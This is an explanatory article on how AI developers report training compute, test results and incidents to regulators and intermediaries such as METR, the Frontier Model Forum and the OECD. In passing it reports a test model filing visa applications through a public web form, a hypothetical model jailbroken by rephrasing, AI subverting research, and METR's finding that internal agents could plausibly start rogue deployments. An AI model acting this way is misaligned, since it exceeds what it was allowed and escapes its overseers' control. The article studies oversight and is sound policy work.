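# Mandatory and voluntary reporting of compute and safety information by AI developers to third parties

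## What is reported, to whom, and under what obligation

Companies that develop AI models have information that outsiders need to judge the risks, including how much computation a model took to train, what data it learned from, what the safety tests found and what has gone wrong since. Some companies publish part of this information, and several laws now require them to disclose part of it. Researchers and legislators have also proposed that developers report in confidence to another body, which would check the report and pass on only what is safe to share. *Reporting* here means giving information to a named recipient, usually in confidence, while *publication* means making it available to everyone. The debate mostly concerns *frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, though each law sets its own threshold for who counts as one.

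Suppose such a company has trained a model but not yet released it. The company knows two things that a regulator, a rival and the public do not: training took 3 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and in a safety test the model refused to help with a cyberattack but gave working help after the testers rephrased the request.

A regulator could use the computation figure to check whether the model is above the threshold for certain rules. It could use the failed test to ask for more tests, or to warn the operators of vulnerable systems before the release. It could also overreact to one bad result, or have the file stolen by a hacker. A rival could infer the company's costs and the model's likely performance from the computation figure, and bring its own launch forward. The failed test might lead the rival to look for the same weakness in its own model, or only to mention the failure to customers.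 The public includes schools and job centres that would like time to prepare for a more capable model, but also people who want to know which rephrasing worked so that they can use it themselves. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, goes through the items that a company could disclose before a training run and finds a similar mixture of benefit and risk in most of them.

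### Why compute comes first

*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in *FLOP*, or floating-point operations, such as a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. FLOP measures the amount of work, not its speed, so a few chips running for a year can reach the same total as many chips running for a month.

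Regulators ask developers how much computation they used to train a model partly because others can check the figure. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) contrasts compute with the other technical inputs to a model, data and algorithms, which people can copy and move without trace. Training a frontier model is hard to hide because it often takes thousands of specialised chips in a large data centre that uses a lot of power. The amount of computation is also easy to measure and report.

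Companies can also report compute earlier than test results, which require a model to test. Pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data, takes months of planning and dedicated hardware, according to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026). A company can therefore state the expected compute before the run begins.

Training compute is also a rough indicator of capability. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) traces the connection to the way a model's *loss*, the error in its predictions, falls in a regular pattern as training compute grows. The same paper warns that the figure leaves out *inference*, the computation a model uses when it runs after training. This omission matters more than it once did. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) stresses that a model's measured performance depends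 on how much inference compute the testers allow it and how they allocate it. Developers can also get frontier capabilities from a model that stays under a training compute threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways to do this, taken from earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing components of existing models, expanding a model, and using unusually large amounts of compute at inference. It concludes that training compute remains a useful pre-screen. A regulator can use a FLOP figure to choose which models to examine, but not to predict much about what the examination will find.

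Recipients can also use the compute figure to check the rest of a report. Belfield points out that the length of a training run, the compute, the size of the dataset and the expected capability should be in some proportion to one another. If a company reports a very large run but a modest expected capability, the recipient has a reason to ask questions.

### The other items and their sensitivity

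The remaining items are training data, test results, safeguards, incidents, and the company's use of AI in its own research. *Safety information* covers the results of risk tests, descriptions of safeguards, risk assessments, and incident reports. Internal use is on the list because companies increasingly use AI systems to build the next ones, and outsiders can see very little of this work.

Chan and colleagues propose fourteen measures for tracking that internal use and its effects, and rate the sensitivity of each. They base the ratings on their own judgment, with a sentence or two of reasoning for each, rather than on a survey of companies. The ratings are still specific enough to rank most of the measures.

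| Sensitivity | What Chan and colleagues place there |
|---|---|
| High | How compute divides among training, experiments, internal use and service to customers; how far AI takes part in high-stakes decisions |
| Moderate to high | Incidents in which AI systems tried to subvert research work; defects in AI-generated work; headcount and performance of researchers; lists of what AI systems may do without approval |
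| Moderate | Compute as a share of research spending |
| Low to moderate | Tests for misaligned behaviour; tests of whether oversight catches sabotage; comparisons of AI with human teams; gains in compute efficiency; how researchers spend their time |
| Low | Benchmarks of AI research skill; staff surveys on productivity |

Chan and colleagues give the distribution of compute the top rating because it shows a company's resources relative to its competitors and how productive its research is. They add that many frontier companies stopped disclosing pre-training compute in 2024. They do not rate total training compute. It probably belongs in the upper half of the table, because it reveals some of the same information as the distribution, though less.

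They do not rate training data either. According to Belfield, companies say they keep it secret because a dataset that competitors lack, or do not know about, is an advantage, and because they may have paid rights-holders for it. He also records the allegation that openness would expose scraped copyrighted material and supply evidence for lawsuits. Regulators have other reasons to be interested in training data. For instance, the presence of biological sequence data bears on whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

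Information about safeguards is hard to categorize because its sensitivity depends on how detailed it is. An overall detection rate reveals little, but a breakdown by attack method could guide attackers. Belfield suggests that a company state publicly whether its security is sufficient and give the physical, personnel and technical details only to its government.

The low sensitivity ratings also need qualifying, because they fit good results better than bad ones. Companies like to publish strong benchmark results, which help with marketing and recruitment, but Chan and colleagues note that companies may omit weak results or report them selectively. The failed cyberattack test in the example above would be much more sensitive than a pass.

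Developers may also call information "sensitive" for reasons that deserve different treatment. Disclosure that helps an attacker harms everyone. Disclosure can also harm the company by helping a rival, causing embarrassment or inviting lawsuits, but the public may have an interest in the facts that would embarrass the company or expose it to lawsuits. Under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit, signatories may withhold commercial information from the public only where disclosure would do harm disproportionate to its benefit to society. They commit to sharing the withheld detail with trusted actors such as their home governments.

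Chan and colleagues recommend that governments build confidential reporting systems for sensitive items. Their four candidates for confidential reporting include both of the items with the highest rating. Such a system might release only totals for the whole industry.

### Who could receive a report

An *intermediary* is a body that receives information from a developer in confidence and passes on less than it received. It takes *custody* of the information, meaning that it holds another party's secrets and has a duty to protect them. It may also use *redaction*, which means removing information from a report before publication. Five kinds of body could act as intermediaries.

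- A non-profit, such as METR, which measures the abilities of frontier models and has examined some of them by agreement with their developers.
- An industry body, such as the Frontier Model Forum, a group of AI companies. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* reported in December 2026 that the six signatories of a White House accord on AI safety had agreed to coordinate their efforts through it.
- An auditor. The same six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.
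- A cloud provider, or more generally a *compute provider*, a company that rents out the data-centre hardware on which developers train models. Amazon Web Services is one. Sastry and colleagues include required reports of training compute from cloud providers among the policies they examine.
- A public office, such as New York's Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. It sits within the state's Department of Financial Services and implements the state's law on frontier AI, as National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains.

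These bodies would not all see the same information. A cloud provider can count the chips a customer rents and the hours they run, but those counts don't show how the model did in a safety test. An auditor with access to internal documents can read the test results, but the company under audit usually pays the auditor. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists four qualities that a government recipient needs: secure handling of information, technical competence, the resources and authority to act, and independence. A non-profit can be competent and independent but still have no power to act on what it learns.

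Kolt and colleagues also propose sending different items to different recipients. Details of training runs, including compute and data, would go only to government. Risk assessments, incidents, near misses and safeguards would go to government, independent experts, and other developers that contribute reports of their own. They concede that the two categories are hard to separate, because a technique for making a model behave as intended is both a safeguard and commercial know-how. Sharing incidents with other developers is also in some tension with the ratings above, in which Chan and colleagues rate at least one class of incident as moderately to highly sensitive.

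### Recipient, obligation and publication

Arguments about reporting often treat three questions as one: who receives the report, whether the developer must make it, and how much the public later sees. Someone who objects that mandatory reporting would expose trade secrets is objecting to publication, or to a recipient that leaks. The complaint that voluntary reports leave the public uninformed is also about publication, and requiring reports would not by itself make them public.

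A developer may decline to join a *voluntary regime*, or leave it, without legal penalty. In a *mandatory regime*, the law requires developers to report and penalises those that fail to. Under either regime, the recipient may be private or public, and much or little of what is reported may be published.

| Obligation | Published later | Private recipient | Public office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Little | A non-profit reads the test results and publishes a short verdict (imagined) | Anthropic informs the US State Department of an incident |
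| Voluntary | Much | An evaluator publishes its findings in full (imagined) | The UK government asks companies about their safety practices and publishes details |
| Mandatory | Little | An auditor required by law sends its findings only to a regulator (imagined) | Large developers file summaries of risk assessments with New York |
| Mandatory | Much | A law orders both an audit and publication of the auditor's report (imagined) | A regulator enters every compute figure in a public register (imagined) |

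The British case comes from Kolt and colleagues. The New York summaries concern catastrophic risk from a company's internal use of its models. The state's law requires large developers to submit these summaries on a recurring schedule, but to publish their general safety frameworks.

Anthropic's case shows that the obligation can be hard to classify. *US requires AI companies to report incidents* (UA.News, relaying Anadolu Agency and Axios) says that the company told the State Department that a test model had submitted 19 visa applications through a public web form in August 2026 and one more in May. The department processed none of them. Anthropic confirmed several incidents in its own published report but did not name the systems involved.

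The White House task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force, described such reporting as a national security duty, not a voluntary step. It is planning a reporting system that would give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards). But the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), and UA.News found no mention of sanctions for companies that do not report. The arrangement is still voluntary under the definition above, although a company that depends on the government's goodwill may not feel free to decline.

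### Where the positions part

Supporters of voluntary reporting want developers to agree to share information and to have some incentive to do so. For Kolt and colleagues, the incentive is that only developers that contribute safety information receive any from the others. The White House accord of September 2026 relies on a public pledge, and the president described the accord as "self-policing" (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders*, 2026).

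Others want the law to require AI developers to report to the state. California has required this for serious incidents since January 2026, and New York's requirement begins in January 2027, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

Another group doubts that developers' own reports are enough, whether mandatory or voluntary, and wants the law to require outside checks. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028 (Tam, *United States*). Under Anthropic's draft federal bill, registered outside evaluators would review each large developer and report imminent dangers to the Commerce Department within 72 hours (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills in Congress, two of which rely on independent verification organisations,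 while the third would place government evaluators inside the companies.

Some people oppose confidential reporting because they want developers to publish the information for everyone to read, and see little need for an intermediary. Others want developers to report less, because they think each extra copy of a secret is another that could be stolen. A person can also hold different positions on different items, such as favouring publication of compute figures but strict confidence for the details of a failed test.

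Much of the disagreement is about facts. The case for mandatory reporting is weaker if companies voluntarily report enough, including results that reflect badly on them. If only the more careful companies report, their reports suffer from *selection bias*, the error that arises when those who report differ from those who do not. The case for any intermediary depends on whether it can keep the information it holds secret and whether the reports it receives are complete. Mandatory reporting may also lead staff who fear a penalty to write down less of what they know.

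## The case for voluntary reporting to a third party

Supporters of voluntary reporting mostly agree with supporters of a law that outsiders know too little about frontier AI, but they disagree about what to do first. They argue that lawmakers do not yet know which questions to ask, and that developers share more with a body that cannot punish them. They add that a private body can start sooner and work in several countries, and that some years of practice would show what a later law should require. Someone who doubts that developers would share more under a voluntary scheme could still prefer one because legislation is slow.

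### Asking the right questions

A law has to state what companies must report. If it requires the wrong information, companies spend effort producing it and the regulator learns little. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which his successor revoked, required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Such a threshold can miss models that rely on inference compute.

Kolt and colleagues note that early drafts of the EU's AI Act did not address foundation models, the general-purpose models on which most current AI products are built. The American order addressed them and called for information about training, but it did not specify what the reports had to contain.

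Incidents are also hard to define. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that a broad definition produces so many reports that the serious ones are hard to find. If the definition is vague, each company decides for itself what counts, and the companies' reports can't be compared. Short deadlines are also a problem, because a regulator that expects a full analysis of causes within days will get an unreliable one.

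These are good reasons to keep the details out of a statute, but weaker reasons to avoid a statute altogether, because a legislature can require companies to report and let an agency revise the form every year. Members of a voluntary scheme can also choose the wrong questions, and they have some reason to choose ones they are comfortable answering.

### Candour

A company that reports a failed safety test risks an investigation by the regulator, and someone who later sues the company may use the report as evidence. The Frontier Model Forum argues that companies will share less if they fear penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive advantage. It adds that if sharing a finding with other developers triggers a duty to report it to a regulator, companies will hold back from both.

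The fear may also affect what a company finds out. One obstacle to reporting that Kolt and colleagues list is that a duty to disclose test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. If developers had to report every failure to the regulator, the company whose model refused to help with a cyberattack until testers rephrased the request would find it easiest not to try the rephrasing. Supporters also point to aviation, where pilots report their own mistakes in confidence.

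The Forum's members are the companies that a law would regulate, so its warning about penalties reflects what they want as well as how they would behave. The argument also concerns the recipient's power to punish, which is separate from whether reporting is mandatory. A law could send reports to an office that has no power to fine anyone. It could also include a *safe harbour*, a rule that protects a company from liability for what it reports. Kolt and colleagues recommend one for the mandatory version of their scheme. Reporting to a private body removes only some of the fear of penalties, because a court may be able to order that body to hand over its files.

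The Forum does not oppose all legal duties. It treats incident reporting to government, which is usually required by law, as a separate tool, and wants voluntary channels for near misses and early warning signs that fall below the legal threshold.

### Speed and borders

A private body can collect reports from developers in different countries without a statute or treaty. A developer in Paris and another in San Francisco can sign the same agreement with it, whereas a regulator in either country has limited power over companies in the other.

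On 9 November 2026, seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, signed a common text at a meeting that French President Macron convened, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The developers promised to provide information about known risks, and non-sensitive evaluation results would go into a public directory. The British, Japanese and Finnish leaders supported the effort. The French announcement gave no timetable or sanctions, so the text is evidence that companies and governments can agree across borders, but not yet that anyone will report.

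The claim about speed is less convincing. The Frontier Model Forum launched in July 2023 with a mandate to build a channel for sharing safety information, and its members signed an agreement to do so in March 2025, some twenty months later. In the last year of that period, the Forum worked with the companies' experts and lawyers on the scope and the legal protections, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. California's legal duty to report serious incidents took effect about nine months after the signing.

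### Learning what to require

Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers first report more than the law requires and that lawmakers then adopt the parts that work. The signatories of the White House accord leave room for the same sequence, stating that as technology evolves, it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). Exercises such as METR's with individual developers could also show which documents a company can hand over and which ones a reviewer finds useful.

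Lawmakers can learn from a trial of voluntary reporting only if they can see how it went. They need the forms, the definitions, and an account of which reports were useless and why, but they don't need the confidential information in the reports.

### Who would receive what

Kolt and colleagues propose two versions of their scheme, one voluntary and one that is part of a regulatory regime. Both divide the information among recipients in the same way, and appendices on cybersecurity and biosecurity show which recipients would get particular items. The independent experts, who come from universities and civil society, also advise the government on what to ask.

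| Item | Government | Contributing developers and independent experts |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers and data-centre locations used for training | Yes | No |
| Biology-related training data | Yes | No |
| General skill at biological science | Yes | No |
| Results of tests for help with dangerous pathogens | Yes | Yes |
| Theft or leak of a model's *weights*, the learned numbers that make it work | Yes | Yes |
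| Measures against jailbreaks | Yes | Yes |

Under the rows on biology, a rival may learn whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, but not how good it is at biology in general. This makes sense for protecting commercial secrets, but fewer people should see the more hazardous result if the aim is to keep dangerous knowledge within a small group. Kolt and colleagues address this problem partly by requiring the experts to have strong security, and partly by letting a developer give evidence of dangerous capabilities to some government bodies and not others.

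A report on the failed cyberattack test would go to all three groups. It would describe the dangerous use that testers observed and leave out the model's architecture, training methods, compute and data. The copies for other developers and experts could also omit the company's name to protect its reputation, but a government body with good security would get the name.

This kind of anonymity is fragile because, as Kolt and colleagues concede, the choice of tests may identify the company. The small number of frontier developers also makes the source easier to guess. If six companies contribute, a company that receives another's report can rule itself out and has a one-in-five chance of guessing the source without reading the report.

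### Committing in advance

When reporting is voluntary, each company has a reason to let the others go first, because a company that reports its failures while its rivals stay quiet is the only one embarrassed. Kolt and colleagues therefore propose that developers all commit at the same time to reporting, before any of them knows who will have bad news. Each developer would also pay a deposit on joining and get it back in instalments as long as it took part in good faith.

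Suppose each company pays in $50 million and gets back $10 million a year for five years. A company that leaves loses the whole $50 million in the first year but only the last $10 million by the fifth, so the payment gives members the least reason to stay once the scheme is well established, unless they renew it. A company that leaves would also stop receiving the other members' reports. It has a financial reason to stay only while these two losses, plus any damage to its reputation, exceed what it expects to lose by reporting.

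Someone must also decide whether a company has acted in good faith. Kolt and colleagues do not settle who would decide this or who would hold the money. If the members judge one another, they may be lenient because each could later need the same leniency from the others.

### A coordinating office for dangerous capabilities

Reports can also go to a single office that sorts them and alerts *defenders*, the people who can respond. The design comes from software security, where a researcher who finds a flaw first tells the software's maker or a coordinator, so that the maker can fix it before attackers learn of it. For AI, the finder might be the developer, an evaluator it has hired, or an independent researcher. The defenders might include a cybersecurity agency, other AI companies, or firms that make DNA to order.

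If a developer finds partway through training that its model can break into power station control systems, it could report this to the coordinating office, which would pass the report to the national cybersecurity agency. The agency would repeat the test, and the developer would tighten security around the model. Grid operators would then use the same model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems, ideally before a less careful developer builds a similar model.

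The report would identify the developer and the model, and give the results of all tests for dangerous capabilities, the measures in place, and the amount and location of the training compute. It would leave out architecture, datasets, and techniques for training and fine-tuning, because these are commercially sensitive and someone might steal them to build a competing model. Kolt and colleagues would send most of this withheld material to government. The proposals differ because their recipients have different needs. A defender protecting a power station needs to know what the model can do but not how the developer built it, while a regulator trying to anticipate the next model may need to know both.

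An office of this kind could operate with or without a legal duty to report. If reporting were voluntary, the developer could promise by contract to provide accurate and complete information, and the recipients could promise to keep it confidential, use it only for agreed purposes and not pass it to competitors. The office could be outside government, which might let it start without new legislation and hire staff more easily. But a government office could more readily call on the security agencies that would have to respond.

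### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum runs a voluntary reporting channel, though among competitors: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They share information about weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks; threats, such as attempts to steal or manipulate a model; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, including help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Their agreement doesn't list training compute or training data.

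Only member firms receive the information, and the Frontier Model Forum aims to get it to the teams that work on each problem. Members may use it for nine purposes, such as testing models, improving safeguards and planning for incidents. The legal arrangements also protect intellectual property and keep the exchange within competition law, which restricts what rivals may tell one another.

The results are harder to judge. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* announced that members had shared jailbreak collections and improved safety protocols, among other things. In May the Forum claimed concrete improvements across member firms. It did not give the number of reports, each company's contribution, or an example of a safeguard that changed as a result. Its documents describe no outside check on whether a member has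 shared everything it should. A comment on an online forum, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, points out that the full agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot tell how, or whether, the Forum enforces it. The lack of a public text also limits what a legislature could learn from the agreement.

Companies have also used the channel against a common rival. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, the three companies share information through the Forum to detect *adversarial distillation*, in which a competitor trains its own model on their models' outputs without permission. US officials estimate that unauthorised distillation costs American AI companies billions of dollars a year in profit. Companies have a clear reason to share evidence of distillation, since it harms all of them, but reporting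 a failed safety test could hurt the company that reports it. The Forum's work on distillation is therefore little evidence that companies will report against their own interest.

The Forum plans to try sharing information with companies outside its membership, but Chinese developers may be slow to join a body that their competitors use to catch them copying. That would make it harder to build a channel that works across borders.

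### The OECD questionnaire

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs a more public scheme. In 2023 the G7 countries agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, as part of the Hiroshima process. Since February 2025 the OECD has invited developers to answer a questionnaire on how they follow the code. Developers from any country may take part, and companies such as Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Japanese telecommunications company NTT have done so.

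The questions cover how a company identifies and manages risks, secures its systems, handles incidents and governs itself. The OECD publishes the answers but does not audit them. This is voluntary publication rather than confidential reporting, and the answers are general because rivals and the public see the same text as regulators. For example, a company can truthfully say that it tests its models for help with cyberattacks without disclosing that its latest model failed those tests.

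### The White House accord

The accord, whose full title is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed the accord and belong to the Forum. Nvidia and Elon Musk's company, which some accounts call xAI and others call SpaceX, signed the accord but do not belong to the Forum.

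Each signatory agrees to four layers of control:

1. It monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release, including whether they break into systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An external auditor or evaluator makes an independent assessment of the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor.

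The accord gives an outsider a formal role, which the Forum's agreement does not. But the auditor reports to the company's own board, and none of the four layers sends its findings to the government or the public. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, so two auditors could reach the same verdict on very different evidence. The companies are to meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices.

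Under the timetable that the White House announced on 3 December 2026, the companies are to hire their auditors by the end of December but have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum standards for internal controls in place, according to CNA. The auditors may therefore start work before there are agreed standards for them to apply.

### When the news is bad

Critics of voluntary reporting object that a company can leave just when its report would matter most. The company in the example may have been willing to take part while its models passed their tests. Once a model has given working help with a cyberattack, the company has more to lose by reporting, and it can legally stop. A scheme that loses members in this way would receive mostly favorable reports.

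Defenders reply that leaving has consequences even without a fine. People would notice the departure, and journalists and employees would ask what the company had found. A bank or hospital that buys AI services could make membership a condition of the contract. Insurers could charge more for cover, or refuse it, if a company would not show them its reports. The departure might also lead to the law that the rest of the industry hopes to avoid, so the other members have a reason to press the company to stay.

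The reply is fairly strong against open withdrawal, at least for companies that sell to cautious customers. It is much weaker against a company that stays in the scheme but leaves the failed test out of its report. Nobody outside the company sees the omission, so reputation and customers exert no pressure. The threat of legislation is limited in a similar way, because lawmakers will not respond to a problem they have not heard about.

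Insurers are in a better position than customers here. In many countries a company that conceals a known risk when it buys a policy can lose its cover, so hiding the failed test could be costly later. This would work only if insurers were willing to cover harm from frontier models and knew enough to ask about the right tests.

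## What developers have given METR under voluntary agreements

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) has run the fullest trial so far of voluntary reporting to an intermediary. The Berkeley non-profit studies whether developers are on track to lose control of *AI agents*, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. It began by testing single models. In 2026 it examined four companies at once, spent eleven weeks studying one company's internal data, and placed six staff inside that company. No law required the companies to give METR access, so the terms show what developers will agree to voluntarily.

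Donations provide most of METR's funding, and a small part comes from a contract with the European AI Office. METR takes no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. It accepts free access to models and many free *tokens*, the units of text companies use to measure model usage. In a dispute, a company could withhold the models and data METR needs for its work, but it could not cut off the money METR uses to pay salaries, as it could with an auditor it had hired.

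### From single models to whole companies

METR's list of evaluations starts in March 2023 with GPT-4 and Claude. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR described its early work with Anthropic, OpenAI and others as informal pilots, and said it did not yet have formal arrangements or access commitments. Some later arrangements required METR to submit evaluation reports to the company for approval.

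METR can do some of this work without developers' permission. According to its list, it tested models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family with no company involvement. Such tests show what a released model can do, but they provide no information about the models a company keeps for itself, how much compute it used, or what has gone wrong internally.

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report arguing that the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was very low, though not negligible. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company shared both redacted and unredacted drafts with METR, so METR could see exactly what the public version would leave out. METR agreed with the company's assessment.

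METR (2026) reviewed two versions of the next such report, on Claude Opus 4.6. One was the public version of 11 February, and the other was a revised text METR received on 3 March. METR expected Anthropic to update the public version to match the revised text, and promised a new review if any change materially affected its opinions. Without such a promise, a company could publish a different text from the one that was favourably reviewed.

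By then METR had decided that reviews of single models were too narrow. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a plan to assess each company as a whole at regular intervals and to combine the results into a public assessment of the industry. Companies use their newest models internally, sometimes for months, before releasing them, so an evaluator whose reviews are timed to product launches sees those models late or not at all.

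### The pilot with four companies

METR first tried the plan with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, over an assessment window from 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the five-step process.

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw *chain of thought*, the working text that a model produces before its answer.
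2. Each company also supplied non-public information about what those models could do, how its staff used and monitored AI internally, and how fast its progress was.
3. METR wrote a private report for each company.
4. Each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose.
5. METR wrote one public report on all four.

The companies had the right to approve the facts they had supplied, but not the public report. METR sent them a draft as notice a week before the planned publication date, and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information they offered. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start small *rogue deployments* (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not make them highly robust.

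METR calls the editorial terms a meaningful improvement on its earlier arrangements. It also says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

The most important of these is *silent exit*. A company could leave the pilot for any reason, without METR telling anyone, until it approved the first piece of its non-public information for publication. In the steps above, that approval comes after METR has written its private report, so the company whose model gave working help with a cyberattack could have joined the pilot, read METR's account of the failed test, and left.

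Letting companies leave quietly removes the publicity that defenders of voluntary reporting say would deter them from leaving. The four named companies all stayed to the end, and the promise of a quiet exit may have helped persuade them to join. But readers of the public report cannot tell whether a fifth company joined and later withdrew.

The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admits is a subjective judgment. Several interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without a note. At the top of the report, METR states that, apart from the redactions it marks, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. A reader who trusts METR can therefore infer that the missing material would not change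 the conclusions, but cannot tell how much is missing or which company asked for most of the cuts.

METR's wish to stay on good terms with the companies affected the content too. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, and in some cases it left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its core assessment. METR gives these omissions as an example of how its working relationships affected its decisions, which suggests that it would have kept some of them if it had not depended on the company.

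METR also tried not to invite prominent comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. A regulator deciding where to send its inspectors, or a bank choosing a supplier, would want those comparisons more than almost anything else in the report. Omitting them also removes pressure on the weakest company to catch up. But METR had a practical reason to omit them, because a company that expected to come last would have been unlikely to join.

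A reader commenting on METR's summary argues that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. The terms of the pilot fit that claim fairly well, but METR's conduct is weaker support for it, because METR itself published the list of limits, including those that reflect badly on its independence. METR also asked that future assessments, by any assessor, have clearer standards for what companies should disclose to the assessor and the public.

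### A negative review

Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 included a section on the dangers of automated research and development, the use of AI to build better AI. In May, two months after the pilot, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported that section's conclusion.

Much of the criticism concerned a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the company's models. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size and the granularity and framing of its questions. METR's earlier research had also shown that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR added that Anthropic's argument missed the possibility that AI might speed up research substantially before it could fully automate it.

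METR published a negative review of Anthropic's work, and it could make some of these points only because Anthropic had given it the material. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the company shared its survey questions, details of its follow-up with participants, an internal review of the report, and some results of its monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR had also seen five passages that the public version omits.

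Three months later, Anthropic gave METR much deeper access on the same subject. This is good evidence that METR can criticise Anthropic in public and keep working there, but weak evidence about other companies or other kinds of criticism. Anthropic presents itself as welcoming scrutiny, so shutting METR out would have damaged its reputation. METR's complaint was also about the quality of an argument. A company might react differently if an evaluator wanted to publish an embarrassing fact, such as an undisclosed dangerous test result.

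### Eleven weeks on Anthropic's internal data

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They published their findings on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. This matters for safety because dangerous capabilities could appear with little warning if AI systems greatly speed up the development of their successors.

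The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reproduces METR's summary of what it could see:

- benchmark scores for internal models, with sample tasks;
- training compute in many areas of the company's work;
- past gains in the efficiency of algorithms, data and hardware use;
- headcount, and which staff were responsible for which advances;
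- spending over time on running AI agents;
- the amount of code that staff produced, and surveys of how much they thought AI helped them;
- internal documents on research that AI had done autonomously;
- about fifteen interviews with key staff, on topics agreed in advance that left out particularly sensitive ones.

Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive in a few cases. The two employees who worked most closely with METR collected data, did analyses for it and met its staff frequently.

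Two subjects on this list, the division of compute and the number of researchers, rank at or near the top of Chan and colleagues' sensitivity ratings. One company voluntarily gave METR data on both. This is the best evidence for the argument that developers will tell a body that cannot punish them more than they tell the public, but it comes from a single company with which METR had spent years building a relationship.

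METR estimates that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

A narrower calculation supports the estimate. Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, that score has risen at an estimated 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This interval covers only the uncertainty in the trend of the scores. METR's overall judgment is a wider range, 1.3 to 3, which also allows for doubts about whether the index measures the right thing.

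METR lists reasons why the index could make recent AI progress look faster or slower than it is. The index concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, and AI may be improving faster at those than at others. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. On the other hand, some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and the index has sometimes understated the growth of AI's real-world effects.

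METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed most of the acceleration, about 80% according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026), to Anthropic's use of AI in research, though with a lot of uncertainty. Staff told METR that AI sped up research mainly by assisting people and less by working alone.

A regulator that received accurate compute figures for every model Anthropic trained could not have told from them that progress had doubled in speed. METR needed the compute data to rule out one explanation for the speedup, and benchmark scores, efficiency data and interviews to find a better one.

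Confidential access also changed the estimate. Anthropic had given a figure of 1.7 times in the technical documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure is higher because it included unreleased models, according to Infobae. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that there were three of these models, known to METR by codenames, and that their training ended between July and October. Someone who looked only at public models would have had less reason to think that progress had sped up.

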